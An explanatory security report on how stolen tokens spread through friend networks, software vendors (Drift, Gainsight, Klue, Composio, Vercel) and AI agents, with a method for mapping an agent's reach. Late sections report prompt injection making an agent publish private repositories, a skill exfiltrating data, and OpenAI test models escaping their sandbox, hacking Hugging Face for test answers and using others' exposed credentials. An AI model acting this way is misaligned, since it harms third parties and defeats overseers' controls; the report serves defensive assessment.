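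Facebook's first estimate was too high. In *Facebook Login update*, published on 2 October 2018, Rosen reported 50 million stolen tokens. The company reset those and another 40 million belonging to people who had been looked up with "View As" in the previous year. Ten days later it lowered its count of stolen tokens to 30 million. At 23andMe, the early totals rose instead. Early totals usually rise when they cover only confirmed victims and fall when they cover everyone the attack might have affected.

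Facebook noticed an unusual rise in activity that began on 14 September, recognised it as an attack on 25 September, and closed the vulnerability within two days. Resetting the tokens ended the attackers' access without anyone changing a password.

In decisions adopted on 12 December 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €251 million. Of this, €130 million was for failing to build data protection into the design, €110 million was because the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" to personal data, and €11 million was for leaving information out of the breach notification and not documenting the breach properly. Most of the fine concerned the link itself, whereas the regulators' remedies in the 23andMe case dealt mostly with logins. A token that allowed only a video upload would have been far less useful to the attackers.

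### Well-connected people and tight groups

The shape of a friendship network affects how quickly an attack like this spreads. Suppose a club has an organiser, who is friends with everyone, and five couples, whose members are each friends with only their partner and the organiser. An attacker who steals the password of one of these 11 people at random has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of getting the organiser's account. If the attacker instead picks a random member and then moves to one of that member's friends at random, the chance rises to 5 in 11 (about 45%), because the organiser is friends with everyone else. Well-connected people, or hubs, are therefore likely to lose their accounts early in an attack that follows friendships.

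Suppose the attacker controls the account of Ana, who belongs to one of the couples. Her friend list shows her partner and the organiser. Taking over her partner's account reveals nobody new, since his only friends are Ana and the organiser. Taking over the organiser's account reveals the other eight members. In a tight group, each further takeover mostly shows the attacker people they have already found.

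Both effects are large on the real network. The average Facebook user in 2011 had 190 friends, but Ugander and colleagues calculated that following a random friendship leads to someone with 635 on average. A user with 100 friends would have 9,900 friends of friends if each friend had 99 other friends and none overlapped. The researchers counted 40,300 routes to friends of friends, about four times as many, because hubs make friends likely to have more friends than the user does. Many of those routes led to the same people, so the number of different friends of friends was 27,500, nearly a third lower.

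Symeonidis and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated app installations in networks of up to a million people. When people copied their friends' choices, people with many friends became more likely to install an app, and each installation exposed more people on average. In tightly knit networks, later installations within a group exposed few people who hadn't been exposed already.

An estimate therefore needs to account for how the attacker gets the seeds. Reused passwords give access to a mixture of ordinary accounts, for which the average friend count is a reasonable starting point. An attacker who moves along friendships reaches people with longer friend lists, so that average will be too low.

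### Why the two factors cannot be ranked

Dividing the 30 million stolen tokens by the 400,000 accounts gives 75 accounts taken over for each one. This covers only the last stage of the attack, because the attackers first had to steal the tokens for those 400,000 accounts. Comparing it with the quiz app's 321 therefore doesn't show that the app spread about four times as effectively. eWeek, reporting on Rosen's call with journalists, described the 400,000 as "seed accounts", but the real seeds are the accounts the attackers controlled at the start. The factor was 300,000 accounts taken over per seed if there were 100 seeds, and 3,000 if there were 10,000.

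The totals also measure different things. The 87 million is the most people whose data the quiz app could have collected, based on the longest possible friend lists, while the 30 million is Facebook's count of tokens that attackers stole. The quiz app exposed friends' data but didn't give anyone control of their accounts.

The quiz app could reach only installers' direct friends, so its factor could never exceed the average number of friends per installer. The token theft could continue while the vulnerability stayed open. If the 400,000 people had 635 friends each, their lists contained 254 million entries, including repeats, and the attackers had used only some of them. With a few more days, they might have taken many more accounts, raising the factor above 75.

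## Business software: one vendor's tokens open many customers

An intruder who gets into a software vendor's token store finds many customers' tokens in one place, whereas the attackers who stole Facebook tokens had to move from friend to friend to collect them. A company's exposure then depends on the security of every vendor it has connected, however good its own security is, as The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* points out.

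Between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers used tokens issued to three vendors, Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue, to copy records that other companies kept with Salesforce. Salesforce sells software for recording a company's contacts, sales and support cases. Each customer has its own copy, called an instance, and can connect other vendors' products to it.

Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes these thefts alongside an older method. From mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve an app disguised as Salesforce's Data Loader tool. Each successful call gave the attackers the records that employee could see at one company, so the factor was about one organisation per deceived employee. Stealing a vendor's stored tokens can raise the factor into the hundreds without deceiving any customer.

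### The Drift break-in, step by step

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to handle sales leads. Its customers connected it to Salesforce, and some also connected it to their email.

The attack started in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker had access to the account from March through June 2025 and used it to download files, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. Salesloft found signs of reconnaissance in its own systems and Drift's during those months. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' connections.

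Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce instances between 8 and 18 August. The attacker first ran queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in an instance. A later query listed 20 active users, starting with the most recent login, and another requested up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

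On 9 August the attacker also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens worked only for mailboxes connected to Drift, so the attacker could not open others at the same companies.

Finally, the attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys, including AWS keys and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think this was the main purpose of the theft. Support cases can contain passwords because customers sometimes paste them into requests for help.

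Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift app's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft incorrectly told customers that the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed the email theft, revoked the email tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored with Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens had apparently stayed valid for about a week after the Salesforce ones were revoked. After a break-in at a hub, an investigator needs to check every service that customers had connected to it, including those with no sign of theft.

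The time to containment depends on which event counts as the first unauthorised access. The Salesforce tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known export, and between 142 and 172 days after the GitHub access in March. The second figure is a range because Salesloft gave only the month of that access.

### Organisations, people and stolen credentials

The usual figure for Drift is 700 organisations. Austin Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). By early September 2025, only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected. If the GitHub account is counted as the single seed, the factor is at least 22 organisations per seed and may be above 700. The true figure is probably much nearer 700 than 22, because many companies would rather not announce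 that someone has copied their sales records.

The choice of seed matters more here than in the 23andMe case. The attacker did not start with the stolen customer tokens, so they should not be counted as seeds. Counting them would give a factor of about one organisation per token and hide the danger of keeping them all in one place. The attacker may have started with something even smaller than the GitHub account, such as one programmer's password, but the number of seeds would still be one.

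The people named in the records are a separate group of victims, and nobody has published a total for them. An accurate count would require merging every affected company's contact list and removing duplicates, since one purchasing manager might appear in the records of 30 suppliers. These people only had their data exposed, whereas the attacker could act as the Drift app inside the organisations' Salesforce instances.

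The attacker may also have reached more victims later, using passwords and keys found in the stolen records. These victims would be an exception to the rule that exposure stops after one step. If one company's support cases contained a customer's working AWS key, the attacker could enter that customer's systems even if the customer had never heard of Drift. Nobody has counted such victims. In late August 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had not seen the stolen credentials used in any of its current investigations. That is only mildly reassuring, because the theft had ended about a week earlier and Mandiant sees only the cases it investigates.

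### Salesforce's position

Salesforce said the Drift theft affected "a small number of customers" and came from "a compromise of the app's connection", and that its core platform had no vulnerability. It took the same position on the two later cases. Google and Microsoft agree that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

A platform can work as designed and still let anyone with a stolen token export a company's customer list in bulk. Microsoft found that the thefts often looked like legitimate use, because they came through apps that the customers had approved, and that alerts for suspicious logins gave little warning. It then worked with Salesforce on more detailed activity data, including which connected app performed an action. So the platform could have made such thefts easier to detect, even though the tokens leaked somewhere else.

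Seven hundred companies may be a small share of Salesforce's customers, but they could be a large share of Drift's. Someone estimating the reach of a hub needs the share of Drift's customers, which Salesloft did not publish.

### Gainsight: tokens that had been out for two years

Gainsight sells software for keeping track of existing customers. In November 2025 Salesforce announced that attackers had used the Gainsight connection to get into Salesforce customers' instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gainsight Cyber-Attack Affects More Salesforce Customers* reported that Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three affected customers and later a longer one. Gainsight did not disclose how many customers were on the longer list. The company said it had notified a "handful". Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected instances, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises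 major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025).

Some of this gap may come from the difference between "affected" and "potentially affected", and some from whether instances or organisations were counted. CPO Magazine reported Google's count of 200 instances as 200 organisations, but a large company can run several instances. The same article says that over 1,000 organisations had connected Gainsight to Salesforce. If each of the 200 instances belonged to a different organisation, the compromise reached about a fifth of the organisations it could have reached.

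The age of the tokens may have limited how many customers the attackers reached. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, wrote that the attackers had reused tokens obtained around August 2023, and that these worked only for customers where they were still active.

His account also affects the Drift count. Tokens taken in 2023 can't have come from a theft in August 2025, so unless Parameswaran's date is wrong, the Gainsight and Drift cases have to be counted separately. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reported, however, that the Gainsight attack stemmed from the Drift theft, which had also affected Gainsight. If so, Gainsight's customers would be the missing victims of the credential search, and Drift's factor would need to include up to 200 more instances.

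The date is uncertain because the investigators never identified the source of the tokens. They found no evidence that the tokens had come from Gainsight's systems, but the logs went back only one year, so they could not have recorded a theft in 2023. The logs are better evidence about the autumn of 2025, and Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* says that Mandiant found no sign of an active attacker in them.

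The reported start date also moved earlier as the investigation went on. In the first indicators that Salesforce shared, the earliest unauthorised access was on 8 November. A later alert from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, dates the access from 23 October to 19 November, or 27 days. Any company that searched its logs only from 8 November would have missed the first two weeks.

### Klue: a forgotten credential

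Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and gives it to the customers' sales staff. An attacker used a credential that Klue had created four years earlier, in 2022, for a limited pilot of a connection to another product. Klue had abandoned the connection but never revoked the credential, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*.

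Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which reports the security company CrowdStrike's findings, describes the seed as a GitHub personal access token, a string that gives a programmer's tools access to stored code. On 11 June 2026 the attacker used it to add code to the service that connects Klue with other products. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on 12 June. Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced the customers' credentials the same morning. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

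The attacker therefore had access to Klue for about a day, compared with at least 12 days for Drift, but still exported data in bulk from many companies. Revocation could not recover what the attacker had already copied. A group calling itself Icarus demanded money from the victims. A second group then said it had obtained the data from Icarus, but Icarus told Klue that the second group had only samples.

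The often-repeated figure of 195 affected customers comes from this second group, which had a motive to exaggerate because it was demanding payment. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* found roughly two dozen companies that had confirmed the theft themselves. Klue has hundreds of customers, so 195 is plausible, but some of them, such as Autodesk, may never have connected Klue to Salesforce. The factor is between about 24 and 195 organisations per seed, and Klue's summary gives no number that would narrow that range.

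The security company Huntress, one of the victims, published an unusually detailed account (Huntress, 2026). It lists nine services, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom, whose connections Klue switched off during its investigation. An estimate of the worst-case reach should include all nine, but the confirmed thefts involved only Salesforce and Gong, a service that records and analyses sales calls. For Huntress, the Salesforce data covered customers and partners, while the Gong data covered only its own employees.

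Huntress also examined the files that Icarus posted. The attacker had exported everything the token could reach, and many files held only system logs. One file's name suggested that it held Stripe payment data, but Huntress had never used the Stripe connection and the file contained little more than dates. Counting the stolen files would therefore have overstated the severity of the theft.

The number of people exposed can be very uncertain even for one victim. LastPass, which makes a password manager, said that the attacker had accessed customers' names, contact details and support cases in Salesforce, but not their password vaults. It has about 33 million users and did not say how many of them were in those records, so Klue's factor in people exposed per seed could change by millions depending on that number.

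The cases compare as follows:

| Vendor | Seed | Organisations reached | Duration | Not disclosed or not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft (Drift) | A GitHub account | 22 confirmed by September 2025; over 700 potentially | 12 days from first export to revocation; GitHub access began in March 2025 | How the attacker entered GitHub and AWS; people affected |
| Gainsight | Old tokens, number unknown | A "handful" notified; over 200 instances potentially | 27 days; theft of the tokens dated to about August 2023 | Where the tokens came from; length of the customer list; people affected |
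| Klue | A GitHub access token | About two dozen confirmed; 195 alleged | About one day | How the attacker got the GitHub token; number of customers and people affected |

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* (September 2025) lists the gaps for Drift. It isn't possible to calculate a factor for Gainsight. If the attackers started with a bundle of loose tokens, each token was a seed and opened roughly one instance. If they took the bundle from a single store in 2023, that store was the hub and the factor could be 200 or more.

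### What larger collections of incidents add

Three famous cases can't show how far a vendor break-in usually spreads. A 2021 study covered 897 incidents since 2008 that had each affected several organisations, and the median number of organisations was four. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies security data, did the study for RiskRecon, a company that rates vendors' security.

The study's median of four organisations is a useful correction to 700, but it isn't the typical result of breaking into a vendor either. The study used a commercial database of known losses, which misses undisclosed incidents. It also excluded, by definition, every break-in that harmed only one organisation, and including those would lower the median. The study covered many kinds of shared incident, most of which did not involve a store of tokens.

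Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* instead measures how often an outside company plays a part in a breach. The share was 30% in the 2025 edition, double the previous year's. Verizon's definition is broad and includes breaches through flaws in a vendor's software, where the vendor may have held no customer tokens. The report also relies on cases that police forces, security firms and other partners contribute, so some of the increase could come from a change in who contributed what. Even an accurate share would not give an amplification factor, because 30 companies breached through vendors might have had 30 different vendors or all had the same one.

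### One login as a hub

Single sign-on lets a person log in to many services with one account at a company such as Google or Facebook, which makes that account a hub for the person's other accounts. The natural measure of spread here is the number of accounts taken over per stolen login. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (2018), Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested attacks on 95 web and mobile services to see what someone who had hijacked the main account could do on the others. The attacker could often keep control for a long time, and most services gave the victim no way to end it. The researchers proposed a "single sign-off" that would revoke access everywhere at once.

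Facebook's token theft in the same year could have been a large real example, since the tokens might have given the attackers access to other services that accept a Facebook login. Facebook said it found no evidence that the attackers had tried this.

The 2018 results are too old to use for a current estimate. The nearest successor is probably *Pre-hijacked Accounts* (Sudhodanan and Paverd, 2022), which examined a related attack in which the attacker creates an account with the victim's email address before the victim signs up, then keeps access after the victim starts using it. At least 35 of the 75 services tested were vulnerable. Neither study measured how many services an ordinary person has linked to one login, and the factor depends on that number as much as on how many services are vulnerable.

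### Why published cases overstate the typical factor

A vendor break-in that reaches one customer usually looks like a breach of that customer and may never be reported as anything else, whereas one that reaches 700 is named, prompts several investigations and is included in reports like this one. Extortion adds to this imbalance in coverage, because criminals announce the thefts they hope to be paid for, and a long list of well-known victims puts more pressure on the vendor.

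Studying only public cases can greatly overstate how many customers an attacker reaches through one vendor. Suppose 100 vendors suffer break-ins in a year. The attacker reaches two customers in 90 of the cases and 200 in the other 10, so the average is about 22 customers per break-in and the median is two. Now suppose that all 10 large cases become public but only 9 of the 90 small ones do. The 19 public cases would have an average of 106 and a median of 200. Even if every report is accurate, that average is almost five times the true one, and the median is 100 times the true one.

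Collecting more published cases doesn't solve this problem, because they will have gone through the same selection. A researcher could get a better sample by taking every vendor that holds tokens for other companies, recording all its break-ins over several years, and counting the customers reached in each, including the many cases where the number is zero or one. An insurer or a platform such as Salesforce might be able to do this with its own records.

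The number of organisations reported in a published case can instead be too low, as 23andMe's early totals were. The two errors will not generally cancel out, because one comes from which break-ins become known and the other from how completely anyone counts the organisations affected.

For a company deciding whether to connect a new vendor, the published cases are still good evidence that one forgotten credential can be enough for a break-in, and that an attacker can copy many customers' records in a day. But they are poor evidence of how likely this is. To estimate how far a break-in at the vendor could spread, the company should ask how many customers' tokens the vendor stores and how many still work.

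## Mapping what an AI agent can reach

A company has to ask its vendors which tokens they store, but it can find out for itself what its own AI agents can reach. That takes an inventory, which someone should make before an agent starts work and repeat whenever its access changes. It has six steps:

1. List the agent's credentials and the scope of each.
2. List the data and actions that each credential opens.
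3. List everyone who can put text in front of the agent.
4. Search the data within reach for further credentials.
5. List the other agents and the people who act on the agent's output.
6. Draw the result as a graph.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent as a sales assistant to answer customers' emails, update their records and look up prices. The agent can read and send mail from one employee's mailbox, which holds messages exchanged with 2,000 people. It can read and edit a customer database covering 50,000 people, including 1,500 of those 2,000. Its only other tool lets it read a shared drive, where 40 files contain working credentials such as passwords and keys. Those credentials open other systems with records on 150,000 people who appear in neither the mailbox nor the database.

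### Credentials and what they open

The sales agent's connectors hold three tokens, one each for the mailbox, the database and the drive. The reviewer should look for tokens in each service's list of connected apps as well as in the agent's settings, because an old connection can disappear from the settings while its token still works. Klue's attacker got in with a credential for a connection the company had abandoned years earlier.

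Tools that run on an employee's own computer are easier to miss. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it may be able to open any file the user can. Its settings can also be stored in a single project's folder, but the paper's detector reads only the settings in the user's profile, so it misses servers added to a single project.

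The reviewer then has to work out what data each scope exposes and what actions it allows. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of permission in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software. With a delegated permission, an app can open only what the signed-in user can open. An application permission works without a user and may cover the whole organisation. A resource-specific permission covers only a particular team or chat in Teams, the workplace messaging program. Permissions with very different reach can have similar names. An app with "User.Read" can read the signed-in user's profile, while one with "User.Read.All" can read everyone's.

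The list should cover the agent's *effective authority*. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines this as every operation the agent can bring about on any resource at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. For the sales agent, this includes sending mail from the mailbox and reading the drive. It also includes whatever the agent could do with the credentials in the 40 files, although nobody meant to grant it that access.

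To count the people whose data the agent can reach, the reviewer needs names or email addresses from each source, so that nobody is counted twice. If one source covers 2,000 people and another covers 50,000, the reviewer can't tell from those totals that 1,500 people are in both.

The agent's access also depends on who created it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten specialists who oversee companies' use of AI, reports that agents usually run with their creator's highest level of access. One interviewee described a colleague who can see patients' health records, builds an agent and shares it, so that everyone who can use the agent can also get at the records. The interviews show how this happens, but ten are too few to show how common it is, and both authors work for Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI. A reviewer should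 still ask who built the agent and who else can use it, because an attacker who takes over any of those users' accounts may also gain the creator's access.

### Who can put text in front of the agent

Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text to the sales agent, including strangers. Colleagues can send it text by saving files to the drive, and customers can do so if the database stores comments they type into a web form. The agent therefore has many more possible attackers than users.

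The inventory should also include tool developers, because a model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which are also text from outside. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents can discover new MCP tools while they run, and no central authority checks that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects. An inventory can therefore go out of date even if no one at the company changes a setting.

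An agent is most dangerous when it combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Security researchers call this the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues point out that checking permissions one at a time won't reveal this danger, because it comes from the combination. The sales agent's mailbox provides all three by itself. The combination can also build up during a task, because information the model has read stays in its working text after the permission to read it ends. The reviewer should therefore list everything the agent can access during a session, even if it never has access to all of it at once.

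### Further credentials and people who trust the output

The search for credentials should cover the mailbox and the database's free-text fields as well as the drive, because people paste passwords wherever they are working. The Drift attackers searched support cases for this reason. For each credential, the reviewer needs to find out whether it still works, which system it opens and whose records are there. The reviewer then has to search those systems too, because they may hold more credentials. For simplicity, this example assumes that the systems the 40 files give access to hold none.

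The sales agent has no tool for logging in to those systems, but it can email the credentials to an attacker who controls it, and the attacker can then use them from anywhere. A map that shows only what the agent can do with its own tools would miss the 150,000 people.

Other people and agents can also extend the attacker's reach by acting on what the agent writes. A customer might pay an invoice that arrives from the employee's real address, or a second agent might read the customer database and follow an instruction planted there. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried about chains in which a company's agent talks to an outside agent that has access to yet another agent. They wanted diagrams showing an agent's direct connections and those two or three steps away. The reviewer should mark these links as possible, because each one works only if the person or agent at the other end complies.

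### Account access graphs

The reviewer can draw the map as an account access graph, a model from research on personal accounts that Sven Hammann and colleagues introduced in *User account access graphs* (2019). People can often get into one account through another, for example by resetting a password through email. Checking accounts one at a time misses the weaknesses that these connections create.

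The graph consists of points and coloured arrows. Each point, or *vertex*, is something like an account, a device or a credential. An arrow, or *edge*, from A to B means that A helps to open B. If several arrows of the same colour lead to B, a person needs everything at the start of those arrows to open B. Different colours show alternative ways to open B. Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is the set of vertices, C is the set of colours, and E is the set of edges, each written as a triple of start, end and colour.

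Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, illustrate this with a phone and an email account. Unlocking the phone takes either the phone and a fingerprint, which red arrows could show, or the phone and a PIN, which blue arrows could show. The email account opens with a password, or with a text message if the owner has forgotten the password. Since the locked phone displays incoming messages, a thief can recover the email account without knowing the password or the PIN. The researchers call this a *backdoor*, a recovery method that lets in an attacker who couldn't use the normal login. An attacker who gets into an account this way can also get into any accounts that can be opened from it.

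Interviewers worked with 20 people, mostly in their twenties, to draw graphs of how their accounts and devices gave access to one another. Each graph had between 30 and 59 vertices, even though the interviewers did not try to list every account. In 14 graphs, a phone, tablet or computer provided more ways into other accounts than anything else did. Seven people had loops, such as two email accounts that could each recover the other. Participants tended to underestimate how much depended on their most important accounts and devices. The sample is small, but if people misjudge their own accounts, a company shouldn't rely on employees' memories of what they have connected to an agent.

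Saša Radomirović, one of the researchers who developed the model, also applies it to organisations, in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*. An agent's map needs one addition. Account access graphs record what opens what, whereas an estimate of amplification must also show whose data each step exposes. The sales agent's map could look like this, with each row representing a link:

| From | To | What the attacker gains |
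|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can email the employee | The agent | Possible takeover through prompt injection |
| The agent | Mailbox | Takeover within the token's scope; exposure of 2,000 correspondents |
| The agent | Customer database | Power to edit records; exposure of 50,000 people, including 1,500 of the correspondents |
| The agent | Shared drive | Exposure of the files, 40 of which contain credentials |
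| The 40 files | Other systems | Takeover of the accounts that the credentials open; exposure of 150,000 further people |
| Mailbox and the employee's phone | Accounts that she can reset by email | Nothing without the phone |

The last row needs two arrows of the same colour because getting into those accounts takes both the mailbox and a code from her phone. Without the code requirement, access to the mailbox would be enough. Stealing the mailbox's refresh token from the connector would be a separate route, shown by two arrows in another colour because the thief would also need the connector's credentials.

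Some entries will be unknown. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores how hard each account is to break into. If an attacker needs several things to get in, the score is based on the hardest one, or on the easiest if any one of them is enough. The researchers gave the lowest security score to recovery email accounts they couldn't examine. A reviewer who doesn't know what a credential opens should likewise assume it opens everything it plausibly could.

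The map also has to be updated as the agent's access changes. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the model to show how access changes when users or attackers add or remove credentials and accounts.

### How much access agents have beyond their tasks

Many agents can reach far more than they need. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user logs in with an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's store of code) the user can open. But summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

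One cause is that services offer only broad permissions. An app that needs a user's flight confirmations, for example, has to request access to all her Gmail messages, because Google offers nothing narrower. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps for Google Workspace and judged that 50 (81%) requested more access than they needed. They inferred each app's needs from its description and chose the apps for variety, so the percentage is only a rough guide to apps in general.

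Longo and colleagues tried to compare the permissions of Microsoft 365 apps with their descriptions, but only 1,069 of more than 8,000 apps showed both. Users can install the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams or Microsoft's general marketplace, but only Teams shows any information about the permissions the app will request. Many of the apps that did publish a list of permissions requested access across the whole organisation, such as permission to read and change its directory of users.

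Measurements of agents' own tools give a less direct answer. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers and found network functions in 56%, functions that control the operating system in 48%, and file functions in 24%. The servers typically run with little or no isolation from the rest of the computer. These figures show what the servers can do, but much of it may be necessary. For example, a weather tool has to use the network.

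*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring excess. It examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. The software ran each suspicious skill on realistic tasks and checked whether the request authorised each action and whether the task still worked without it. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (about 10%) did something that the request hadn't authorised or didn't require. When the request was for a graph of the past week's work sessions, one skill also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history.

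That 10% is much lower than the 81% for Google apps partly because it counts what skills did, whereas the Google study counted permissions that apps requested and might never use. Even the 10% may be too high. Wu and colleagues tested their software on 200 skills, half of which overreached, and it scored 94.5% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Overreach is much rarer among all skills, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the 6,590 than they did in the test.

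An agent given powerful tools is also likely to use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. A user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), found that people grant agents too many permissions, as they have long done with apps. The consequences are probably growing, because agents increasingly act as well as read. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

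Most of these samples come from public marketplaces, so none of the percentages describes the agents that companies run. A company can get a better figure for its own agent by comparing the permissions in the inventory with those the agent has used over a few months. Removing the unused permissions is one way to limit what a compromised agent can do.

### One employee's grant: Context.ai and Vercel

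An inventory of approved agents leaves out the ones that employees connect themselves. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, was not a customer of the AI company Context.ai. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account for Context.ai's consumer product, whose AI agents produced documents and could act in a user's other apps. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let them apply to its company Google Workspace.

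In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one affected customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached systems that held customers' environment variables. These are settings that software reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. The attacker could read the ones that customers had not marked as "sensitive". That option was off by default, according to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), and a single project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables.

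Vercel could have found the employee's grant by listing the outside apps connected to its staff's Google accounts. Its customers could not have found it, since most had no reason to know that Context.ai existed. They could only have noted that Vercel stored their keys in readable form, and then marked those keys as sensitive.

Nobody can calculate the amplification factor, because Vercel said only that the attack affected a "limited subset" of customers and, after a wider search, a small number of additional accounts. Trend Micro first described exposure across the whole platform over 22 months, then corrected this to specific teams over about two months. The attack may have spread further through the stolen keys. One customer said that OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, about a leaked key that he kept only at Vercel. This is a single report, but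 a search for credentials should reveal onward links of this kind.

Vercel told customers that deleting a project was not enough, because the stolen keys might still work elsewhere. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, almost six months after disclosing it.

### An internal agent as the way in: Composio

Composio connects AI agents to other services and stores the tokens for its customers' users, which makes it the same kind of hub as Drift. In May 2026 an attacker took control of an AI tool that Composio used internally to monitor its systems and report failing connectors. According to Composio (2026), the attacker moved from this tool to the systems that repair connectors automatically, and then to the environment that runs customers' tools. An inventory limited to customer-facing agents would have left out the monitoring tool, even though it was only a few links away from the stored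 tokens.

The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections and 41 others, at least 19 of which were Composio's own test accounts. Composio says this was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. With the internal tool as the only seed, the factor is about 5,000 connections per seed. If the attacker could have reached every active connection, the worst case was more than 300 times the number obtained.

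The count of 5,042 connections may be too low. The attacker probably also had access to a temporary store of 5,241 API keys, the strings that Composio's customers use to manage their connections. Composio revoked all of them without establishing whether the attacker had taken any. It also stopped showing users' tokens to holders of such keys. Before that change, one stolen key might have exposed all of a customer's connections. The keys can't simply be added to the count, because each one could have exposed thousands of connections or none.

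The attacker also used tokens for some employees' Gmail accounts to enter secondary systems that accept an emailed sign-in link instead of a password. On an account access graph, the mailbox would have an arrow to each of those systems.

Composio's customers had to work out their own exposure while Composio was still investigating. One of them was Hyperagent, an AI agent service, whose *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes how the scope grew. On 21 May Composio told Hyperagent that the breach affected a small number of its users' GitHub tokens. Two days later Hyperagent itself found more unusual activity, and Composio could no longer rule out that the attacker had reached the other tokens. Hyperagent then switched off every connection that ran through Composio.

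Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, had used Composio for its Slack agent and automated workflows. It had built its GitHub and GitLab connections itself, so they were never at risk, even though GitHub made up nearly all of the confirmed leak. Mintlify's customers would have had to ask which company stored each token to know which connections used Composio. An inventory should record the company that stores each token, which may not be the company named on the product.

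The map should also record who can revoke each token. Composio says that the share of connections it can't revoke is under 5%, but even 1% of 1.7 million connections would be 17,000. Google, for example, refuses some revocation requests when a company's administrator approved the app, so the administrator has to remove it. The 5% figure probably covers only OAuth connections, because Composio also says that it can't revoke most connections that use an API key from the other service. The user has to cancel those keys at that service. Composio and Hyperagent both warned that deleting a connection on their own pages doesn't necessarily end access at the other service.

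### Credentials that nobody delegated: OpenAI's test agent

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models reached systems that no inventory of its delegated access would have listed. No outsider had taken it over. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access and let the models install software only through an intermediary server. The models found an unknown flaw in that server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

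The models also accessed four accounts on four services with credentials that other people had left exposed in public. They passed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reported that the agent had also run code in an environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to anyone. This may have been one of the four. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had accessed a limited set of the company's internal datasets and several credentials for its services.

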